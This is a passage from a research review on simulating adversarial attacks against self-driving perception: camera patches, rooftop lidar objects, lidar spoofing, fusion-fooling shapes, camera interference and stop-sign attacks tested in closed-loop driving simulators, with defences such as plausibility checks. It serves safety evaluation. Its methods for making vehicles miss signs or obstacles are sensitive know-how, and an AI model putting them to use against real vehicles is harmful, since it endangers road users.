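Patches made for one CO3D scene hardly worked in another, even on the same kind of object. Their success rate fell close to the rate at which the classifier returned the target class without any patch. In REAP, one patch could work on many signs of a class, but those patches were made from 50 photographs instead of one view, and REAP counted any missed or misclassified sign as a success. The CO3D result shows a weakness of patches optimised for a single scene and a single wrong class. An attacker who optimises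 over many scenes might avoid it.

On the Waymo scenes, Yuan and Zhang tested only whether the patch made two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, miss the sign. They report attack gain, the increase in misses compared with the clean render. The gain fell off faster than on CO3D, and moving the camera to one side often weakened the patch more than moving it to the other. This is partly because the anchor view was not frontal, so one direction led towards the front of the sign and the other towards its edge. The two detectors also missed the sign in different conditions. The paper presents the Waymo results as curves without an overall rate, so they can't be compared with the success rates in REAP.

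Each series of test renders changes only the distance, the angle or the sign's position in the image, whereas all three change together as a car approaches. If a sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, for example, it is about 6 degrees off the direction of travel at 30 metres, 17 degrees at 10 metres and 31 degrees at 5 metres. A patch that works under each change separately could still fail during an approach, or the sign's increasing size could make up for the worse angle. The method could render such an approach, which REAP's single photographs cannot show.

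### How far the street results can be trusted

The validation does not cover the case that matters most for driving. It tested whether a classifier would output a chosen wrong class, while the Waymo test measured whether detectors missed signs. Yuan and Zhang draw their main conclusions from near and medium distances, where the renders agreed best with the photographs, but in the validation those distances were less than 3 metres. At 20 metres, a sign looks about a seventh as wide as at 3 metres. If AdvScene's error at longer distances also applies to detectors, the Waymo curves overstate the danger, but confirming this would require testing printed patches on roadside signs.

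A reconstruction can change what a detector finds even when the scene contains no attack. Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) compared the output of detectors and a mapping model on real and rendered driving images in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, because a test in a reconstruction is informative only if the models respond to real and rendered images in the same way. Further training made the models less sensitive to rendering errors. Attack gain partly corrects for these errors by subtracting the signs that the detector already misses in the render without the attack. It can't correct for errors in the rendered patch, such as blurring that stops the pattern from fooling the detector.

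AdvScene also leaves out changes in light, shadows, weather, motion blur and reflections, and assumes a mostly static scene. Other reconstruction methods cover some of these. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects in Waymo sequences separately from the background, so a program can edit each one. *R-PGA* (2026) uses Gaussians whose lighting can change to design adversarial camouflage. A study that combined these features with printed tests could separate the effects of light and viewpoint, which AdvScene cannot do.

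Real video can also provide many views of one patch without reconstruction. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, tracked a flat surface through each clip and recorded its position and visible parts in every frame, so that a program could draw any texture onto it. For some scenes they filmed a plain white patch in the same place as the printed one to make tracking easier. They optimised one texture for each of three models that predict a person's next action. On kitchen videos not used in the optimisation, these textures made an average of 41% of the models' correct predictions wrong, compared with 5% for a random texture. A similar recording from a car would keep the real background and the car's real approach to the patch. But the camera could not leave its recorded path, and the published formula pastes the texture without adjusting its brightness to the scene.

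### Changing a street with a generative model

Researchers can also use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to redraw part of a real photograph. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained such a model to repaint vehicles so they blend with their surroundings and escape detection. On a general photo collection, the average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 85.6% to 15–17%.

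A painted car may be easier to detect than these results suggest, because the model generates a new appearance for every photograph, so no single paint job has to work from several sides. Fang and colleagues state that their method does not explicitly model three-dimensional shape, material or viewpoint. When they projected edited images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone, the detector's confidence dropped. The effect can therefore persist when a physical object is photographed, but a projected image for one view is much easier to get right than paint on a moving car.

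Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, altered the road's appearance with a program called MIRAGE. It encodes a nuScenes scene with a diffusion model, then searches near that encoding for a version that misleads MapTR, a model that maps lanes and road edges from camera images. The true road layout guides the generator so that the lanes stay in place, and a text description can steer the changes towards shadows or wet asphalt. MapTR's detections of road boundaries fell by 57.7%, from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene. A roadside patch reduced them by 19.2%, and direct changes to the image's pixels reduced them by 72.0%. The 57.7% fall is measured against the original photographs, so some of it may come from the diffusion model redrawing the scene rather than from the attack.

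Wang and colleagues also roughly copied two of the patterns in chalk on a closed road. The pattern meant to remove road boundaries left both boundaries in MapTR's output but made the line between the lanes disappear. The pattern meant to add boundaries produced a false pedestrian crossing and a short piece of false boundary. Both results are dangerous errors, but they only loosely match the intended ones. Random chalk marks would have been a useful control, since any unusual drawing on the road might cause errors.

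Driving world models, which generate camera images of how a scene might continue, could eventually show a patch throughout a simulated drive. To test the patch, the model would have to redraw its fine pattern correctly in every frame. Yuan and Zhang avoided generative editing in AdvScene because it can produce a convincing picture while changing the small details that determine whether an attack works. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) attacks the world model itself, rather than using it to test patches, by manipulating inputs such as maps and the boxes around objects.

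## How are attacks on lidar, sensor fusion and the camera signal simulated?

A printed pattern changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it barely affects a lidar, which measures distances. To mislead a lidar, an attacker has to change the shapes around the car or send the sensor false signals. Other attacks add light to the scene or disturb the camera's electronics. Simulating each of these attacks requires its own model of how the sensor turns the world into data.

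### Placing an object in a lidar scan

A lidar sends out laser pulses in many fixed directions and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after time $t$, it hit a surface at distance $r=ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. For example, a pulse that returns after 133 billionths of a second hit something 20 metres away. The measured points form a point cloud.

Ray casting adds an object to a recorded point cloud. The object is a mesh of triangles, like the cars in CARLA. For each laser beam, the program checks whether the beam hits a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ by solving

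$$o+s\,d=(1-u-v)\,a+u\,b+v\,c$$

where $o$ is the position of the lidar, $d$ is the beam's direction and $s$ is the distance along it. The beam hits the triangle if $s$ is positive, $u$ and $v$ are at least zero, and $u+v$ is at most 1. If it hits several triangles, the nearest one counts. The new distance for beam $i$ is then

$$r_i'=\min(r_i,\,s_i)$$

with $r_i$ the recorded distance and $s_i$ the distance to the object. If a beam originally reached a wall at 30 metres and the object is in its way at 18 metres, the point on the wall disappears and a point at 18 metres replaces it.

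*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses ray casting to design objects that hide a car when placed on its roof. It also describes a simpler version that adds the object's points to the scan but keeps all the original points, including any that the object would block. Keeping them probably causes little error on a roof, because many of the blocked beams would otherwise have gone into the sky.

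To find the roof of each car in the KITTI dataset, they fitted a three-dimensional car model to the recorded points and took its top 20 centimetres. They started with a rounded shape up to 1.4 metres wide and 1 metre high, and moved its 162 corner points to lower the detector's confidence in the car underneath. An extra term in the loss kept the surface smooth. They optimised the object on 6,864 cars and tested it on 6,544 others, so one shape had to work on many cars. For detectors that convert the points into a grid in a way that blocks gradients, they used a genetic algorithm that tried 16 shapes at a time, kept the best and made new candidates by combining and randomly changing the others.

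The best shape hid 77% of cars from the detector PIXOR and 81% from a variant of it. It hid 58% from PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32% from PointRCNN, which processes individual points. Against PointRCNN, it almost never worked on cars close to the lidar, which reflect many more beams. An object made for PIXOR hid only 8% of cars from PointPillars, while one made for PointPillars hid 55% from PIXOR.

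Tu and colleagues count a car as hidden unless the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 70%, seen from above. An attack therefore counts as a success even if the rooftop object only shifts the box so that it overlaps by 65%, although a planner would still receive a detection of something there.

They also started from ordinary cargo and moved its surface by at most 3 centimetres. The table shows the share of cars hidden from PIXOR. The last column is for a detector trained on cars with random objects on their roofs.

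| Object on the roof | Unaltered | Optimised | Optimised, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% |

The first column may be the most useful for safety, because people do drive with canoes on their roofs. Training on random objects also did not reduce accuracy on unaltered scans, where PIXOR's average precision was 74.4 before and 74.9 after.

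Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, repeated the experiment with a plain sphere as a control. They optimised objects on KITTI and tested them both there and on synthetic scans from CARLA. Their success rate is the relative fall in mAP, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. Here it is for four detectors, with boxes compared from above:

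| Detector | KITTI: sphere / Tu's method / Cheng's method | CARLA: sphere / Tu's method / Cheng's method |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 10.2% / 15.5% / 23.9% | 33.5% / 35.8% / 41.8% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% / 2.3% / 14.0% | 37.9% / 25.4% / 35.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% / 13.1% / 15.0% | 29.1% / 27.3% / 29.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% / 3.3% / 7.8% | 43.9% / 38.8% / 43.0% |

On KITTI, the optimised shapes usually harmed detection more than the sphere did. In CARLA, the sphere harmed detection at least as much as both optimised shapes for three of the four detectors. Without the sphere as a control, a 43% fall for SECOND would have looked like a successful transfer from real to synthetic scans, although almost any object of that size would have caused it. PointPillars was the exception: in a CARLA scenario where another car cuts in, its mAP was 0.61 with nothing on the roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with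 an optimised object.

Both studies model only geometry. A real lidar also records how strongly each surface reflects the pulse, which depends on the material. Tu and colleagues chose detectors that ignore this value, and Cheng and colleagues set it to zero for all points. Lidar beams are also sparse, so fine details in an object's shape can fall between scan lines. With 0.4 degrees between neighbouring lines, an object 1 metre high intersects about seven lines at 20 metres and three at 50 metres.

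### Adding points where there is no object

In a spoofing attack, the attacker sends light to the lidar, which registers it as reflections and reports points where there is no object. To simulate this, a program writes the false points into a recorded scan. The difficulty is knowing which points an attacker could actually produce.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) limits the attacker to 200 spoofed points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, based on measurements on one lidar, the VLP-16. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces about 2,000 points and fills about 15 degrees, so the attacker cannot copy a nearby car.

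Sun and colleagues found that a complete copy was unnecessary. A car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another car also produces few points, and detectors learn to recognise it. The team moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones to a spot just in front of the lidar. All three detectors reported a car there every time, usually with almost unchanged confidence. A real car that close could not produce so few points, because nothing stands in front of it to hide the rest.

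For the large test, they took 100 sets of points from real scans and made another 100 by ray casting a car model. They moved each set to the target position, shifted every point onto the nearest laser beam and removed any points that exceeded the attacker's limits. Then they merged the sets with about 15,000 KITTI scans. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported a car at the target position with a score above its default threshold. Attacks with more than 60 false points succeeded in over 80% of scans for each of the three detectors. The ray-cast sets worked about as well as the recorded ones.

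This attack requires no knowledge of the detector. By comparison, Sun and colleagues used an earlier white-box method to make 20 sets of points that fooled one detector, but none of them fooled the other two.

Retraining two of the detectors on spoofed scans only lowered the attack's success rates from 84% to 70% and from 88% to 80%, and it made the detectors worse at finding real cars that were hard to see. A program called CARLO cut the average success rate to 5.5% by checking whether each detected car is physically plausible. Because a laser beam cannot pass through a car, CARLO looks for boxes that contain too much empty space or have points behind them that a real car would hide.

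These results depend on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, and later measurements show that the assumed attacker was too weak in one respect and too strong in another. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars. On the VLP-16 they could inject over 6,000 points, far more than the 200 that Sun and colleagues had assumed. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine on which they could produce a chosen shape, such as a car.

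One reason is that many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random. A false signal then arrives at the wrong moment relative to the real pulse, so the point appears at the wrong distance. If the timing is off by $\varepsilon$, the distance is off by $c\varepsilon/2$, so an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. A simulation of a newer lidar should therefore scatter the false points along their beams. If it places them on the surface of a car, it will overstate how often a false car appears.

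Random timing does not stop every attack. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024), existing spoofing attacks can still succeed more than 35% of the time against industry-grade detectors. Sato and colleagues found that an attacker can also make real objects disappear from the scans of newer lidars, because this requires only moving the objects' points, not arranging them in a particular shape. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the affected points as close to random noise. A program can simulate this by replacing the recorded distances in part of the scan with random ones. CARLO would help little here, because it checks the boxes that a detector reports and cannot restore a missing one.

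### One shape for two sensors

Many self-driving systems combine camera and lidar data, a technique called sensor fusion. If a sticker fools the camera, the lidar may still detect the object. This protection depends on the attack not affecting both sensors at once.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested that assumption with objects on the road, such as a traffic cone with a slightly damaged look. A change in shape affects both sensors, because it moves points in the lidar scan and alters the outline and shading in the camera image. In outline, the optimiser looks for the shape $S$ that solves

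$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[J\big(f(R_{\text{cam}}(S,\theta),\,R_{\text{lidar}}(S,\theta))\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ is the object's position relative to the car, $R_{\text{cam}}$ and $R_{\text{lidar}}$ produce the camera image and the lidar scan, and $f$ is the complete fusion system.

Both renderers must use the same $S$ and $\theta$. If the program optimised the image and the scan separately, it could produce a dent that fools the camera and a bulge in the same place that fools the lidar, and nobody could build that object. The renderers also have to account for the sensors' different positions on the car.

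The camera and lidar respond very differently to the same change. Suppose a corner of the cone is 10 metres away and 20 centimetres to the side of the camera's line of sight. Moving this corner 5 centimetres sideways shifts it by about 10 pixels in the Waymo front camera's image. Moving it 5 centimetres towards the car shifts it by only a fifth of a pixel, but changes the distance the lidar measures by almost 5 centimetres.

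Another difficulty is that many lidar detectors first sort the points into cells and calculate values for each cell, such as the average height. These values jump when a point crosses from one cell into the next, which gives the optimiser no usable gradient. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a smooth approximation.

Cao and colleagues tested three types of object in 100 KITTI scenes each, against the fusion systems of two open-source driving programs, Apollo and Autoware. The attacks succeeded in more than 91% of cases, and objects made for one fusion system fooled another about 75% of the time. They then 3D-printed objects. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up, both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In 100 runs in a driving simulator, the car hit an altered cone every time and never hit a normal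 one.

The normal cone is a good control, and the results are strong evidence that fusion does not guarantee safety. The physical tests are too small to give a reliable success rate, because the 108 frames resemble one another and 17 successes at 20 positions would leave a 95% interval of about 64% to 95%. The main attack was also white-box. Fusion may still help against stickers, because they leave the lidar data almost unchanged.

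*SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on vehicle perception, still describes multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat. Fusion seems to have no shared benchmark comparable to REAP or PADetBench, so it is unclear how newer fusion models would perform against the same objects.

### Projected light and shadows

An attacker can also change the light on a surface without touching it. In a simple model, the brightness of pixel $i$ is

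$$x_i=\rho_i\,(E_i+P_i)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $E_i$ is the light already there and $P_i$ is the light from a projector. Suppose a sign reflects half of the light that reaches it. In daylight, with $E=1$, a projection with $P=0.1$ raises its brightness from 0.50 to 0.55. At night, with $E=0.05$, the same projection raises it from 0.025 to 0.075, which is three times as bright. A simulation that draws the projected image equally strongly by day and by night will therefore give misleading results for one of them.

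A shadow instead removes light, blocking direct sunlight but not light from the rest of the sky. If the sky provides 20% of the total light, the program multiplies the pixels in the shadow by 0.2. A more accurate version uses separate factors for red, green and blue, because light from a clear sky is bluer than sunlight.

Shadows are easier to add to a photograph than projections. The program can add a shadow just by darkening the recorded pixels, provided the surface was in full sun. To add a projection, it needs the surface's reflectance $\rho$, but a photograph records only the product of $\rho$ and the illumination $E$. A white wall in weak light and a grey wall in strong light can look the same, yet a projection would be much brighter on the white one. A game engine has both values because whoever built the scene entered them.

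Some attacks affect the camera itself. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists several that others have demonstrated, including strong light that blinds the camera, a laser that changes the apparent colour of a traffic light, and ultrasound that disturbs the image stabiliser. A program can imitate glare by adding brightness to the pixels and capping the result at white, and a shaking camera by averaging several slightly shifted copies of the image. The amount of added brightness and the size of the shifts have to come from measurements on real cameras.

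### Electromagnetic interference with the camera

Liao and colleagues studied electromagnetic interference, which disturbs the image data on the way from the sensor to the computer and produces coloured strips across the picture.

The strips result from how a camera records colour. Each point on the sensor measures only one colour. The points form groups of four, with red and green in one row and green and blue in the next. Software later calculates all three colours for every pixel. If a row is lost to interference, the software can treat the next row as the missing one and assign its values to the wrong colours.

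To simulate this, Liao and colleagues choose the affected rows and replace each value in them with the one from the row below. In a row of red and green points, green values replace the red ones and blue values replace the green ones. In a row of green and blue points, red values replace the green ones and green values replace the blue ones. The program then reconstructs the colours as a camera would.

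Suppose a red tail light has a red value of 200, two green values of 40 and a blue value of 30. After the swap, the red value is 40, the green values are 30 and 200, and the blue value is 40. The average green value is 115, so the light looks green. A neutral grey surface would not change, because its values are all equal. This may be a weakness of the method, which starts from finished photographs. In a camera's raw data, the values for grey are often unequal until software corrects them, so real interference could leave visible strips on a grey road where the simulation leaves none.

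Liao and colleagues checked their simulation against images from an earlier study by a partly overlapping group, who had re-photographed 100 ordinary photographs under real interference at three strengths. The interference was mild (1 to 6 strips), moderate (7 to 12) or severe (13 to 20). Liao and colleagues added the same number of strips in the same places to the original photographs, then ran 12 detectors on both sets. The average loss in mAP did not differ significantly between real and simulated interference.

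The lack of a significant difference is encouraging, but it does not prove that the results are equal, especially with only 12 detectors. A stricter check would have set a maximum acceptable difference in advance and tested whether the results stayed within it. It would also have compared detections image by image, which the validation of AdvScene did not do either.

For the traffic test, they sorted 10,000 BDD100K photographs by weather, scene and time of day, then randomly divided each category into four equal parts. They left one part unchanged and added strips to the other three, using a different strength for each. Three models then detected vehicles and marked the drivable area. The table shows the average relative loss across the models, in mAP for vehicles and in overlap between the predicted and true areas for the drivable area.

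| Condition | Vehicles, mild | Vehicles, moderate | Vehicles, severe | Drivable area, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% | 13.7% |
| City street | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% | 12.5% |
| Residential street | 11.8% | 37.8% | 60.9% | 13.0% |
| Day | 13.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% | 13.1% |
| Night | 14.7% | 39.1% | 63.7% | 11.8% |
| Clear weather | 13.7% | 41.4% | 65.5% | 12.7% |
| Rain | 12.3% | 36.9% | 56.3% | 11.0% |

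The strength of the interference affects the results far more than the driving conditions do, and day and night hardly differ. The clearest difference, seen with all three models, is between highways and other roads. Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city streets make the models use finer details. Another possible reason is that vehicles on a highway often look smaller because they are farther away, so a strip can cover more of each one. Grouping the results by vehicle size in the image would help decide between these explanations.

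The smaller differences are less certain. Liao and colleagues write that interference affected vehicle detection least in snow, but this is true only at moderate strength, where one of the three models has an outlying score. They also tested each strength on a different set of photographs, which adds random variation to comparisons between strengths.

The modest loss for the drivable area can hide serious errors. In some images, a model marked the oncoming lane as drivable after the attack. Liao and colleagues show examples but do not report how often this happened. They tested single images, not a complete driving agent, and plan to study systems with several sensors next. Lidar would not necessarily be a safe fallback, since *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes signal injection attacks on lidars too.

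## Does a misread sign make the vehicle drive dangerously?

Most of the success rates reported so far count errors on individual images. A car approaching a stop sign records dozens of images of it and needs to recognise it in only some of them. A tracker can keep track of the sign through images where it isn't recognised, a map may list the sign, and control rules can override a dangerous command. System-level tests include some or all of these parts. Most of the tests below are also closed-loop, meaning that the car's braking and steering change what its camera records next.

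### Why a missed frame need not become a missed stop

The point by which the car must know about the sign depends on its speed and on how hard it brakes. From speed $v$, with deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a vehicle's braking distance is about 15 metres if it brakes hard at 6 m/s² and about 26 metres if it brakes gently at 3.4 m/s².

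Suppose the car can brake hard, so it can wait until it is 15 metres from the sign to recognise it. A camera that takes 20 frames per second records about seven frames as the car moves from 20 to 15 metres away. If the detector has a 90% chance of finding the patched sign in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all seven is $0.1^7$, or 1 in 10 million.

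However, one detection is usually not enough. According to the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, Apollo starts tracking an object only after four detections in a row and stops only after six misses in a row. If the car is already tracking the sign at 20 metres, the chance of losing track of it within the next seven frames is about 2 in a million. If the car is not yet tracking the sign, there is a 15% chance that those seven frames will not contain four detections in a row. The same detection rate can therefore be very safe or fairly dangerous, depending on what the detector found earlier.

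These figures also assume independent frames. If $r$ is the correlation between successive frames, a miss follows a miss with probability $0.1+0.9r$, and the chance of missing all seven frames is

$$0.1\,(0.1+0.9r)^6$$

| Correlation between successive frames | Chance of missing all seven |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 360 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 33 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

The detector misses 10% of frames in every row of the table.

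Memory and maps give the car further protection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker trying to hide the sign must succeed at every moment the system could detect it. A car with a detailed map can also stop where the map shows a stop sign, though this doesn't help if the sign is temporary or the map is outdated.

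### Five attacks and no missed stops

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car drive past the stop line. They printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in at least 400 frames from each.

They then drove a virtual car through San Francisco in the driving simulator SVL, on a sunny day at noon. SVL supplied the correct position of every stop sign, and the program randomly deleted detections at the measured rates. If the printed sign had fooled the detector in 60% of frames at some distance, the program deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a controller that included code from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance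 system. The team ran each test ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, starting the car from different positions.

The five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates of 5.2%, 41.0%, 53.1%, 53.3% and 71.2%, but none caused a stop-sign violation. In almost every case, the attack worked well when the sign was far away and poorly when the car was close to its braking point. For example, YOLO v3 still detected the sign from Zhao and colleagues in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

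The highest success rate, 71.2%, is also much less impressive than it looks. It is the plain average over nine distance ranges for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLO v2. This detector never found the clean sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine ranges count as almost complete successes. Scored the same way, the clean sign would have a success rate of 66%. An average over all distances can also hide what happens at the distances that matter. Between 10 and 15 metres, for example, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one (76% compared with 71%).

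The finding of no violations is also uncertain, because a car that stops correctly in all ten runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. More runs would narrow this range, but they would reuse the same detection rates from the same printed sign. A later results table in the paper includes only cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign, so it omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. At those speeds, these older detectors apparently had trouble detecting even a clean sign in time.

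### What random deletion leaves out

Deleting detections at random preserves how the error rate changes with distance, but it removes most of the correlation between frames. For a weak attack, this makes long runs of misses too rare, so the simulation may show no violations when some would occur.

For a strong attack, the error goes the other way. Suppose the detector finds the sign in only 6% of frames, and the tracker needs four detections in a row. The chance that four given frames all contain a detection is about 1 in 77,000 if the frames are independent, but about 1 in 110 if the correlation is 0.5. With correlated frames, the car would therefore start tracking the sign, and stop for it, more often than the simulation predicts. Random deletion thus tends to exaggerate the difference between weak and strong attacks.

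The team could have reduced this problem by replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses instead of using only its average. But they recorded a separate video for each distance range, so they would still have had to join nine clips that did not come from one continuous approach.

The method also treats every error as a missing sign. If the sticker makes the detector report a speed limit sign, or shifts the box to the wrong place, the simulated car receives nothing. A real planner might respond to the false sign.

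### Two faults in the earlier attacks

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to two choices in how the attacks had used EOT.

The first fault concerns the size of the sign in the image. Earlier attacks had drawn the size at random, with every size equally likely. But a sign seen from a car driving at constant speed looks small for a long time and then grows quickly. At distance $D$, a sign of width $L$ is $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is again the focal length. For a car that starts at distance $D_0$, drives at speed $v$ and takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames until the sign reaches size $s$ is

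$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0-\frac{fL}{s}\right),\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta fL}{v\,s^2}$$

The derivative gives the number of frames per pixel of size. It is inversely proportional to the square of the size, so a sign is four times as likely to appear about 50 pixels wide as about 100. Wang and colleagues used this distribution to choose sizes during optimisation.

The second fault is that the attacks covered distances that hardly affect whether the car stops. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, hiding the sign changes nothing. At very long distances, the detector misses the clean sign anyway. Wang and colleagues limited the optimisation to the distances in between, which they call the system-critical range.

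Both faults push the optimiser towards close views. If it samples sizes evenly between 30 and 416 pixels, 82% of its examples are wider than 100 pixels, compared with only about 25% of the frames within these limits in a real approach. In a separate, purely simulated test against YOLO v2, patches optimised for 30 to 100 pixels had an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for patches optimised for the full range. The patches optimised for the smaller sizes did better between 10 and 15 metres (68.3% against 0%) but worse at 4 to 5 metres (6.7% against 98.6%), where the car can no longer stop in time.

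Wang and colleagues used a method called SysAdv to correct both faults, then printed the new signs and repeated the test. The next table shows the three attacks they corrected. The original versions caused no violations in any of these cases. A dash marks speeds the paper does not report.

| Attack and detector | ASR in the critical range, original → corrected | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
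|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's attack, YOLO v2 | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% | – | – |
| Jia's attack (2022), YOLO v3 | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% | 100% | – |
| Jia's attack (2022), YOLO v5 | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The average over the six cases is about 72%, which matches the paper's claimed increase of around 70 percentage points. The average comes from 60 runs with a few printed signs. Against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, the corrected attack caused no violations until the optimisation included an extra smoothness term, which raised the rate to 10%.

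The average violation rate was 20% when only the size distribution was corrected and 28% when only the range was corrected. Making both corrections had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a tracker can respond abruptly to a gradual change in the detection rate. Lowering that rate from 90% to 60% may change nothing, but lowering it a little further can prevent the car from ever starting a track.

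Faster cars were easier to mislead. The corrected attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in about 98% of frames when the car was 20 to 35 metres from the sign, but in only 4% at 10 to 15 metres. A car at 35 mph has to start braking about 20 metres away, where the attack still works, while a car at 25 mph can wait until about 10 metres, by which time the detector has usually detected the sign.

### How much depends on the tracker and the brakes

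The claim that earlier attacks cause no violations also depends on the car's settings. Wang and colleagues tested Jia's attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two levels of braking. The original attack never caused a violation with hard braking, but with gentle braking it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Across all six combinations, the average violation rate was 18% for the original attack and 98% for the corrected one.

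The reason is again stopping distance. At 35 mph, a car that brakes gently needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to recognise the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller. The comparison doesn't list results for a clean sign, so some of these violations may have occurred without any attack. It does show that gentle braking can make a car more vulnerable if the planner doesn't brake harder in an emergency.

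The result for stop signs did not extend to people, either. Wang and colleagues also tested an adversarial T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. They had printed the signs, but they drew the shirt's pattern onto recorded video. Even the original pattern led to collisions in 47% of the simulated runs, and the corrected pattern raised this to 82%. Against YOLO v3, the original pattern caused no collisions at 25 mph, but it caused them in 50% of runs at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. It would therefore be wrong to claim that attacks on the perception model rarely affect braking in general.

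### When control rules overrule the perception model

Many newer driving agents are end-to-end, meaning that one large model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, or into waypoints, a short list of positions the car should reach next. These agents have no separate sign detector, so the natural way to measure an attack is by what the car does.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving programs in the CARLA simulator. The agents were Rails (2021), NEAT (2021) and TCP (2022). The Carnegie Mellon team used each agent's published code and model unchanged, and assumed an attacker who knows the model's parameters but not the other parts of the agent.

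They drove each agent through the chosen place several times, recorded its camera images, and used them to optimise a patch. To make a car stop, they optimised the patch to move all the predicted waypoints as close to the car as possible, which makes the controller brake. To make it steer wrongly, they optimised the patch to move the waypoints towards a chosen angle. They then loaded the patch into CARLA and let the agent drive.

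In the stopping attack, all three agents stopped in front of the patch on a straight road and did not finish their routes. TCP did so in all three repetitions, but it did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one optimised without corrections for colour and blur. These controls are good evidence that the optimised pattern caused the stop.

The steering attack failed against TCP and NEAT, even though the patch changed the model's output. On the straight road, TCP's waypoints pointed left, towards the oncoming lane, but the car stayed in its lane. A rule in the agent compares the waypoints with the next GPS target on the planned route. If the two directions differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS target. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the attack on TCP succeeded.

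The attack on NEAT still failed after the researchers switched off NEAT's rules. They suspect that the PID controller blocked it. This standard control method calculates a steering command from the present error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. To test whether a stronger attack could get past the controller, they replaced the model's steering direction with a constant wrong angle. The car stayed in its lane with the rules on but left it with the rules off. Wrong steering could therefore get past the controller, but the patch had not changed the waypoints enough.

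The GPS rule protects steering better than braking because it checks the direction of the waypoints but not whether the car should be moving. Wong and colleagues calculate that the rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. However, it relies on correct GPS data, and the paper cites earlier work in which such rules caused driving errors without any attack.

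The study covers only two locations and reports no steering attack against Rails. All three agents use cameras without lidar, while several later agents on the leaderboard combine both. The team also switched off CARLA's lighting for the patch because daylight bleached its colours, so the patch looked equally bright in sun and shade. This probably makes the stopping attack look more reliable than it would be with a printed patch. It does not weaken the finding about steering, since the rules blocked the steering attack even under these favourable conditions.

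### A false stop sign that lasts

An attack that makes a car stop for no reason must also last long enough. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a false stop-sign pattern, disguised as a red camellia, on the T-shirts of virtual pedestrians. They optimised the pattern against YOLO v5 and tested it in CARLA on a different driving agent, so the attack was black-box.

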